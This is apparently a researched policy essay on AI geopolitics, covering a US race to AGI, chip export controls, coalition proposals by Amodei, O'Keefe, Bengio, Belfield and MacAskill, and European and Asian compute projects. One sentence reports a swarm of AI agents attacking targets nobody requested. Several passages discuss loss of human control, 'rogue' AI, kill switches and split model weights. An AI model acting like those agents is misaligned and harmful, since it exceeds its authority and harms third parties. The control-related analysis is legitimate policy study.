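The main texts offer much less support for this premise than the slogan "Manhattan Project" suggests. Aschenbrenner argues against leaving the work to private companies. He doubts that a start-up can keep secrets from Chinese intelligence, and he does not want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon ever made. He also thinks a regulator could not make some decisions fast enough. For example, ambiguous safety tests on a new model might require a three-month delay just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the previous model and is racing ahead. He concludes that a few hundred researchers will end up working in a secure location under government direction.

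*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the claim that protecting AGI secrets requires state control. Aschenbrenner compares these secrets to the blueprints of bombers and submarines, but much of the supply chain for those weapons is private and open. The government could guard military uses of AI in the same way, without taking over the industry.

Even if Aschenbrenner is right about companies, it does not follow that America should act alone. He wants it to involve Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, because together they would have more talent and control the whole chip supply chain. The USCC report that recommends a Manhattan Project for AI also calls for a US-led coalition, though that coalition would coordinate trade and investment policy.

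One argument for going alone is that each partner brings more people to vet and another government that may say no. The record from the Second World War is mixed. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British mission, but the American physicist Theodore Hall passed secrets too. By Aschenbrenner's own account, American officials lost months in 1941 by ignoring a British report on the bomb.

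### What became of the proposals

As of December 2026, no government AGI project exists. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls ran against the security response he expected. His forecast has not failed yet, since he expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028. The government came closest earlier in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned during a contract dispute with Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. He reportedly thought this Cold War law would let him force the company to hand over its technology.

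Congress never set up the commission's programme, and the commission has since turned to other subjects. In 2025 it asked for a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper by the commission's staff, argues that China's open models and its factories strengthen each other, because cheap models spread through manufacturing, logistics and robotics. An American lead on benchmarks might not offset that advantage.

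*US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) describes the commission's latest annual report, which finds a substantial gap in computing power and attributes it largely to export controls. Kuiken, who proposed racing to AGI, now spends much of his time on keeping chips away from China. On 3 December he argued for tighter controls, according to the USCC list of its members' appearances.

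The Action Plan has fared differently because sitting officials wrote it. According to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, it directed the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on exporting American AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was that "the world continues to run on American technology", in the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

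By that standard, the results are poor even in the United States. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance.

### Deny China the chips or sell them?

People who agree that America must lead in AI disagree sharply about whether China should be able to buy American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, traces the dispute to different expectations about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Some expect full automation of this work to give the leader a decisive advantage, while others expect its effects to arrive gradually.

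Anthropic and many China hawks expect the jump. They think the United States has a limited period when its compute advantage matters most, so a chip sold to China now could help a rival at the worst moment. They also argue that American developers can risk slowing down for safety only if China does too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it competes with Chinese developers for customers. Denying those developers chips weakens them and may leave more supply for American buyers.

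Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, regards self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. On this view, tighter controls mainly push China to make its own chips, and the United States loses the chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Huang also has a clear financial interest in sales to China. Stan reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them.

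Huang also has the president's support. He left the company in November 2026 during a scandal over his relationship with an executive at one of its customers, which was under investigation for supplying computing power to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later after "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

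The Hopper sales show that Chinese companies will buy good American chips when they can. Whether buying makes them dependent is another matter, because Beijing has been trying to do without American chips whatever Washington offers. Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under each policy:

| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands chip production successfully |
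|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, but the benefit is far larger if Chinese factories struggle. Huang's argument also requires that the controls themselves cause the factories to succeed. In that case, the choice would be between the top left and the bottom right of the table, and the American advantage would be the same either way. These projections rest on guesses about Chinese industry, so they can show what the dispute depends on but cannot settle it.

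*AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the United States should export computing power, "just not to China". This would keep foreign customers on American hardware without supplying the main rival. But *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American infrastructure also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A country can buy all its chips from Nvidia and still run its hospitals and ministries on a Chinese model, in which case Anthropic and OpenAI lose a customer even though Nvidia earns the same.

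### Does "we must not lose" mean "we must race"?

Three of the premises are empirical claims about how much power AI confers, what China will do, and whether one state works better than several. The fourth, the preference for an American winner, is mainly a value judgement, though it depends on predictions about how each government would behave. Someone could accept all four and still reject the conclusion, because racing is only one way to avoid losing. The United States could also slow China down, guard its own secrets or negotiate a halt on both sides. Anthropic's case for export controls is based on the same fear of a Chinese lead, but it ends with American developers going more slowly.

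Racing makes sense if it improves the odds of coming first by enough to outweigh any extra danger. Suppose, for illustration, that an American lead is worth 100, a Chinese lead 20 and a loss of human control 0. Without a race, the chance of losing control is 10%, and if people keep control, the United States comes first 60% of the time. The expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20), or about 61. If racing raises the 60% to 80%, it is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 17 percentage points to the risk of losing control. For someone who values a Chinese lead at 80, the limit falls to under 4 points. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be.

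Faster development might also reduce danger. In "Racing toward clarity", an essay in a 2025 RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay to support the idea that AGI could reduce wars that start from misperception and miscalculation. Countries sometimes fight because each believes it is the stronger, so a shorter period of uncertainty could be safer. But AI is much harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so faster development could instead make each side less certain of the other's strength.

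The case for a race also assumes that no agreement with China would hold, though short versions of the case omit this. Aschenbrenner argues that Cold War treaties could survive some cheating because each side kept thousands of warheads, and a few more would not have changed the balance. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one side could win with a small secret programme, so neither could trust the other not to start one. This argument depends on the most extreme version of his claim about AI's power. If a short lead is worth less, a country gains less by cheating and a treaty is easier to keep. If it is worth as much as he thinks, China would have reason to attack before it lost, which is one reason critics call the race self-defeating.

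## The case for democracies leading together

Supporters of a coalition of democracies, like supporters of a national race, fear that a dictatorship, most likely China, will be first to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. But they think the United States cannot keep its lead without the countries that help make the chips, and that in return those countries should get at least common safety rules and a share of the benefits. The most ambitious plans would also give them a vote on how to build and use the most advanced AI.

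The best-known proposal for a coalition of democracies is the "entente" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Several researchers had already worked out more detailed plans, and some of them disagree with Amodei about the purpose of such a coalition.

### Why act together?

No single democracy controls the chip supply chain, but the United States and its democratic allies together account for more than 90% of its value, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Each ally can also undo another's export controls. If the United States stops an American toolmaker from selling to China and Japan lets a Japanese competitor take the order, China still gets the machine and only the American firm loses. The US foreign direct product rule only partly prevents this.

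In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wants members to share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. He calls the pending MATCH Act a good first step, but the act fits poorly with a partnership because it would impose American rules on allied companies whose governments refused to match them. O'Keefe would give allies more say. He suggests starting with something like CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War, and adding procedures to restrain powerful members that want to act alone.

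A coalition might also have a larger lead than the United States would have alone. The allies can offer talent, money, electricity and first claim on new chips, though their own data centres would add little because five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that governments could promise years ahead to buy a very large number of chips, to give Nvidia and TSMC more certainty about demand. They could also commission power plants and relax planning rules. He wants the extra lead mainly because it would give the coalition more time. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

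Cost is a weaker reason for pooling than it was two years ago. Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run might take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and tens of millions of H100-equivalents, at least as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Almost no company could pay for such a run, so governments would have to share the cost. But Belfield also warned that big algorithmic improvements would undermine this case. Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with much smaller training runs, and a company that can do that has less need of a government partner.

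Common rules would stop democracies from competing for AI companies by weakening their safety requirements. O'Keefe worries that states will loosen their AI laws to attract capital and talent. Suppose Britain requires three months of safety tests and Canada requires none. A developer can avoid the tests by moving to Canada, but Britain still faces the danger, because a pathogen designed with the developer's model could spread there. If both countries require the tests, the developer gains nothing by moving. Amodei adds that compatible standards would burden companies less. Common rules would not remove the pressure from China, however, which could still lead the democracies to cut corners as a group.

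Aschenbrenner also concedes that a democratic government could turn AI on its own people. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that some of the usual safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues that everyone is in danger if one democracy alone has the most advanced AI and its democratic institutions collapse, but that if several democracies have AI of similar power, the others can resist.

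Forethought's version of this argument is statistical. One country may elect a would-be dictator, but a group of countries that decides by majority is safe unless most of its leaders are would-be dictators. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of being one, the chance of having at least five would be about 1 in 1,100. The real benefit would be smaller, because political movements spread between countries and so the chances are not independent. There would be no benefit if one country had most of the votes, as one does for ordinary decisions in MacAskill's own plan.

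The last part of the case concerns countries outside the group. Those with no frontier developer have reason to build their own AI or turn to China if they expect to get nothing from the winner. Benefit sharing, a promise that those who do not build the most advanced AI will still receive its gains, is meant to remove that reason. O'Keefe says it could include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts, and cash. He thinks the recipients should lead in deciding what would make membership attractive.

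He also warns that if the coalition hands over chips and model parameters, a recipient can leave the agreement and keep them. Providing access through an American data centre avoids this, but leaves the recipient dependent on a supplier that can cut it off. A benefit that is safe for the coalition to give may therefore be too insecure to persuade a country to abandon its own programme.

### Five designs

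*The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 critique by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, quotes Amodei's original entente proposal at length. Under it, the democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer its benefits to any country that supported their strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

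His 2026 version keeps the chip policy and adds obligations for members. They would coordinate their rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, defend one another against hostile AI, and refuse to use AI for repression. Members would also align their medical approval systems so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner. Companies would still build the AI, and Amodei says each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

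O'Keefe also leaves development mostly to companies, but wants a formal organisation, Chips for Peace. Its members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous systems out of non-members' hands. They would negotiate safety standards together and enforce them through national law. Inspectors from the central body and from other members would check compliance, as inspectors do for rules on nuclear safety and money laundering. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan is weakest where governments build AI themselves, because a government is less likely to be strict with its own military project than with a private company.

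Bengio's plan is instead meant to defend people against "rogue" AI systems that have escaped human control. He wants a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly with public money, to develop AI for this defence. The laboratories would share their work with one another but keep much of it from the public so that attackers could not study the defences. A multilateral body would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. He wants the laboratories to be non-profit because investors would push for market share, and independent because governments might want the AI for military or political advantage.

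The rules of these laboratories would forbid using their AI to gain military or economic dominance. This puts Bengio at odds with the entente strategy, half of which is military superiority. A year later, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio was more open to public-private partnerships, in which governments would secure the most advanced work and companies would sell safe products based on it. He still warned that racing to reach AGI before adversaries could greatly increase the risk of losing control.

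Belfield proposes moving frontier training into a single project that the United States leads with its allies and companies. The partners would begin with a pilot, increase their investment only if it worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. To support the project, an international agency would monitor each country's AI regulation and promote access to the technology, and a chip agreement would stop exports of advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. Belfield thinks this project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state, though he expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

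MacAskill makes the most detailed proposal, which includes a draft treaty. He bases it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

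The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, and later investors could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the equity. Countries in good standing would also get access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

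Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52%, could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. But companies that buy shares get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would then need only the founders' consent to make major decisions, and the draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

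The treaty's training limit has a similar problem. Members would need permission to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations, slightly above the highest estimate for any model so far. The project could lower the limit, and MacAskill expects it to change as algorithms improve. He presents the plan as unfinished and says many of the details are surely wrong.

| Design | Who builds | Who decides | Who benefits | What binds members |
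|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente | Companies | Each government, in coordination with the others | Members and countries that support them | Access to chips, trade, mutual defence |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Mostly companies | National regulators, under joint standards | Members, especially poorer ones | Inspections and the threat of losing chips |
| Bengio's laboratories | Independent non-profits | The laboratories, under multilateral rules | Everyone, through safety methods and safe applications | Joint funding and shared research |
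| Belfield's partnership | Governments and companies together | The United States, with its allies | Partners, and others through an international agency | Access to chips |
| Forethought's AGI project | Companies under contract | Members, by equity | Shareholders and countries in good standing | A treaty and shared control of data centres and models |

### Is a race by a bloc still a race?

Tegmark thinks the entente would be a disaster no matter which allies, such as Britain or Japan, joined the United States. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. An uncontrolled AGI would be as bad for the winner as for the loser, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also thinks a Western dash for superiority would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut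 corners on safety.

He proposes going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and that help with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers could not build or deploy AGI until they showed, with numbers, that the risk of losing control was tiny. He cites jet engines, whose chance of failing in any hour must be below 0.0001%. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they would have a common interest in pressing other countries to follow.

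Supporters of the coalition can reply that there are two permanent disasters to avoid, losing control of AI and lasting authoritarian rule. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suspects that Amodei considers authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, much more likely than an AI catastrophe, while many of his critics believe the reverse. This disagreement is central to the dispute because someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5% and the risk of a permanent dictatorship at 50% will accept a good deal of haste to prevent the dictatorship. The commenter also offered a plan for making AGI safe, but Tegmark answered that it contained no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk, which regulators demand for much less dangerous machines.

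Bauschard (2026) grants in *The Race to What?* that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. The entente strategy does not adequately address the danger in the period before the advantage is secure, when China would have the same reason to attack as in a national race. Offering China a share of the benefits helps only if its leaders believe the coalition will keep its word once it no longer has to.

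Since then, Amodei has moved somewhat towards Tegmark's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He now wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with governments helping because some coordination is legally difficult. Attempts to coordinate with authoritarian governments would follow, though the steps need not happen in strict order.

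Unlike the original entente, which relied on scaling quickly, this one relies on democracies slowing down together. That answers part of Tegmark's objection, since countries that have agreed on limits are no longer only racing. But Amodei does not want to stop training and wants the United States to keep its lead, whereas Tegmark would halt AGI development until someone can show that it can be controlled. If nobody can, a coalition is useful only if it is willing to stop, though one that controls the chip supply could more easily make others stop too.

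### Slower and easier to rob?

MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind its competitors. More participants would also make secrets harder to keep. To reduce delay, he would start with a small group and let the United States decide most questions, but the allies would then have a say only on major decisions. Governments that want to restrain one another need the power to block decisions, so a coalition built for that purpose has to accept some delay.

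Bengio's and MacAskill's designs differ in how they would protect secrets. Bengio wants several laboratories to have AI of similar power, so that if one country falls to a dictator or creates a rogue AI, the others can counter it. He thinks the laboratories would also learn faster by sharing their results. But each added laboratory would give spies another place to steal the latest methods. MacAskill would instead encrypt the model's parameters, give each founder a part, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt it. A thief in one country would get only a fragment, but four of the nine founders could block everyone else from using the model.

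He also wants every founder to have access to a kill switch for the data centres, in case the United States tries to take them over after reaching AGI. But a data centre needs the parameters to run the model, so a government that seized the building while the model was running might be able to copy them and disconnect the kill switch. MacAskill proposes splitting the parameters only "if technically feasible".

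### Who may join?

Democracy is the coalition's main claim to authority, but requiring it of every member would exclude useful partners. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January. Qatar has money and energy, which an AI coalition needs, but it is a monarchy, so a strict democratic test would have kept it out.

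Amodei would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that meet the coalition's standards, including the ban on AI-powered repression. Judging a country's conduct is more workable than judging whether it is democratic enough. Someone would still have to do the judging, though, and the coalition would be reluctant to expel a member that supplied much of its electricity.

MacAskill chooses the founding members largely for their intelligence ties and their importance to the chip supply chain, and admits that the result is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. To make it easier for China to become a member, he leaves out Taiwan, the most important link in the chip supply chain. Taiwan could join later but would not have a founder's vote. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should belong. He thinks the agreement will be much weaker without China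 if China manages to build its own chip industry.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to any closed group of countries. An AI-designed pathogen would kill people inside and outside the group, but members could inspect only their own laboratories. Other countries would also have had no part in writing the rules. In the nuclear age, countries formed alliances, but they also created a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency that included rivals. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verification now, and wants a body broader than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

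Broad institutions have often failed, as Ryan acknowledges. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after ten years, when the United States rejected the draft. MacAskill thinks a UN-led AGI project would be less feasible than a democratic one and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. A coalition could act sooner, but it would have no right to inspect Chinese laboratories, so it would be better at coordinating its own members than at finding out what China is doing.

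### Partners or customers

Many American plans, including Fedasiuk's proposal to export computing power, also give allies a large role, but as buyers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommends giving partners access to useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. Such a policy is a national race with allies as customers, because the United States decides what to build, sets the terms of sale, and can change those terms later. In a coalition, allies would have some power that Washington could not take away on its own, such as a vote or a share of the profits.

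By this standard, the entente is closer to the customer model than its name suggests. Members would keep control of their own laws, but the plan doesn't give the Netherlands or South Korea a say in what American companies train. Chips for Peace would give them a say in the safety standards, and MacAskill's project would give them votes and, if the technology worked, part of the key.

According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the order to 12 June, the day after Amodei published his plan for a coalition that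 shares the benefits of AI.

Within a week or so, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were at the G7 summit in France calling for a US-led coalition. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The letter came two months after the United States had shown that it could cut its partners off.

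Critics expect the strongest member to dominate any coalition of democracies. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, criticizes as simplistic Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects to giving the US military even more power under its current president. Bengio now also sees American domination as a danger. The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* reports his warning that Canada must join like-minded democracies to build and regulate AI, or be dominated by the United States, China and their technology companies.

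Forethought's plan would let the United States predominate so that it agrees to take part. MacAskill argues that the likely alternative is an American monopoly in which other countries have no vote. He suggests that the other democracies form their own group before they negotiate with Washington, so that they get the best terms. They could threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". He admits that many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they come to believe that AGI is close and that they will have no control over it.

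## The case for middle powers building their own

Some people want democracies other than the United States to pool their chips, money and researchers so that neither Washington nor Beijing can dictate terms to them. They gained a new argument in June 2026, when an American order cut foreigners off from two frontier models. They disagree about how much to build. The most ambitious want these countries to train frontier models, while others want only enough capacity to switch suppliers if one makes unacceptable demands.

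### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a joint frontier project. The paper discusses "AI bridge powers", countries with a good deal of talent, data and compute but too little to sustain frontier development alone. Yoshua Bengio is one of its 29 co-authors.

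They think each of these countries has two bad options. If it adopts American or Chinese AI, the supplier can steal its data, restrict its access or keep the best models for itself. If it avoids foreign AI, it may fall behind economically and militarily. They argue that bridge powers can feasibly produce frontier models in partnership, and that they need to do so to protect their sovereignty.

The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards, so ten countries that share one model can split the cost ten ways. The cost of using the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

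**Compute.** The blueprint estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. It counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. These numbers come from a database of computing clusters. The counts add up to about 1.4 million, far below Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million, so the database must miss most of the world's chips. The proportions are probably more reliable than the totals. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing and planned capacity could produce a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

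The members' chips would be in many countries, which used to be a serious obstacle because chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one place. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer before sharing its results. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) points out that nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. The methods also don't give Europe more chips, and the paper puts Europe's capacity at about a tenth of America's.

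The most expensive training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025. If that cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as it has in the past, it will reach $6.6 billion in 2028 (0.48 × 2.4³). By a similar calculation, the cost of the leading cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. But these figures cover only one run and one cluster, and a developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and staff. The blueprint projected $5.7 billion for the leading cluster of 2026, but Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of that year. A partnership that budgeted only for training runs would quickly run out of money.

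Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from, or now work in, a country other than the United States or China. The blueprint suggests that a well-funded project with an inspiring purpose could "call home" many of them. But the 87 would include a French researcher who has lived in California for twenty years and doesn't want to leave. Citations also measure academic influence, not the ability to train a frontier model.

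**Governance.** The partnership would have a few core research centres, because spreading staff across every member would leave each centre with too few. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or people, and receive access in return. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it without waiting for every member to agree. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Unlike MacAskill's draft treaty, the blueprint does not set out shares or votes, so it is unclear who would prevail if France wanted to release a model and Canada thought it unsafe.

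Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to bet on better algorithms and on reliable AI for industries that cannot tolerate errors. They do not expect it to match American spending, but they argue that the investment would be worthwhile even if the project never reached the frontier, because members would gain researchers, data and infrastructure.

### Keeping a choice without matching the superpowers

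*Middle power AI agency*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings in September 2026, assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. It proposes "modular sovereignty", meaning that a country has alternatives at enough points in its supply chain that no single supplier can force it to obey. Participating countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each kept control over how it used the results.

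Under this plan, members would still depend heavily on other countries. They would keep buying American chips and would adapt American or Chinese open-weight models where that was secure and cheap. They would also stay in Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, where their interests matched Washington's. They would build their own products for hospitals, electricity grids, ports and defence, where buyers care which country's laws govern the operator. A regulator, for example, may refuse to allow a Chinese controller in a power station at any price.

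Governments could support such a market by promising to buy from it. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, so committing 1% of that to AI from the coalition would provide €20 billion a year without a new tax or common borrowing. Brookings compares this with the early orders that helped Airbus. It contrasts Airbus, which had a company, capital and customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American providers.

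The main weakness is that the coalition would still need American chips, and Washington could attach conditions to them. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, buying them jointly and supporting Asian chipmakers, but admits they would not close the gap in frontier compute. Its plan would make it harder for one government to stop the coalition's most important services, which is a more realistic aim than independence.

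### What is being built

The EU's largest project is a set of "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven. They would more than double the capacity of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites.

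Most of the €30 billion budget is not yet secured. The EU and its members would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that only about €1 billion was committed at the launch and that the chips will still be American. The programme is also late. The Oxford blueprint relied on having five gigafactories by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028.

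Two proposals aim to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. A group that includes the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager published the first in September, according to The Next Web's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, set the same target in a blueprint at the end of November. The Commission has promised only to review the blueprint, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

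Tripling Europe's share of the world's computing capacity would take much more than tripling its own capacity, because other countries are building too. Europe would need six times its current capacity if the world's capacity doubled by 2030, and twelve times if it quadrupled. The gigafactories would add far less than either requires.

Japan and South Korea have smaller programmes with clearer purposes. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, roughly a quarter of one gigafactory, and hopes to finish a robotics model around fiscal year 2030. South Korea supports several competing groups of companies. Its science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts eight Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Brookings considers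 that impressive for the money spent, though the Korean models are not as good as the best American or Chinese ones.

### Three months of one company's spending

Brookings reports that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of about $140 billion each. At the exchange rate McNeil uses, the gigafactories' €30 billion is $34.2 billion:

34.2 ÷ 140 = 0.24

The programme's total funding, including private money that nobody has promised yet, equals about three months of one such company's spending. The comparison is rough because these companies also serve a huge number of customers, which a research project would not have to do.

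In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that a serious attempt at the frontier would cost $500 billion over four years. More than half would buy and house about 3 million chips. Another $65 billion would pay for staff, most of whom, Leicht argues, should come from American laboratories and bring their working methods. About $80 billion would go towards maintaining support among voters and member governments, for example through cheaper electricity near the data centres.

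| Programme | Cost in dollars | Months of one company's average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for the gigafactories | 11.4 billion | 1 |
| Gigafactories, with private money | 34.2 billion | 3 |
| Leicht's frontier project | 500 billion | 43 |
| Europe's computing needs, according to the Commission's president | at least 570 billion | 49 |

The last row shows Ursula von der Leyen's figure of at least €500 billion, which EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) describes as a stated need, not a funding goal.

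Leicht warns that the estimates could be off by a lot. If they are about right, the gigafactories' budget may not cover even the promised number of chips. Leicht's price works out at roughly $95,000 per chip installed in a data centre, so seven sites with 100,000 chips each would cost about $67 billion, nearly twice the planned budget.

Rich countries could conceivably raise this much money, and Leicht compares the sum with special debt packages that Germany has taken on before. But Leicht doubts that governments will commit so much to a technology they still find speculative, and expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out for fear of damaging their relations with Washington. The Oxford blueprint therefore makes a convincing case that middle powers have the resources for a frontier project if they want one, but a much weaker case that their plans so far would be enough.

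### Bargaining, borrowing and testing

Middle powers could instead use the chokepoints they already have. Vestager's group wants willing EU members to use theirs, especially ASML's lithography machines. Brookings opposes using chokepoints to apply pressure because that would invite the confrontation middle powers need to avoid. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has only limited leverage in AI supply chains.

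Withholding machines would also work slowly. The factories that make Nvidia's chips already have lithography machines, so stopping new deliveries would limit their growth long before it reduced their output. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first. Leicht thinks the threat could still serve one modest purpose, persuading the United States to keep selling chips to a joint project. Nvidia would then have its own reason to lobby against a ban. A threat meant to preserve trade is more believable than one meant to change American AI policy, because both sides would lose if Europe carried it out.

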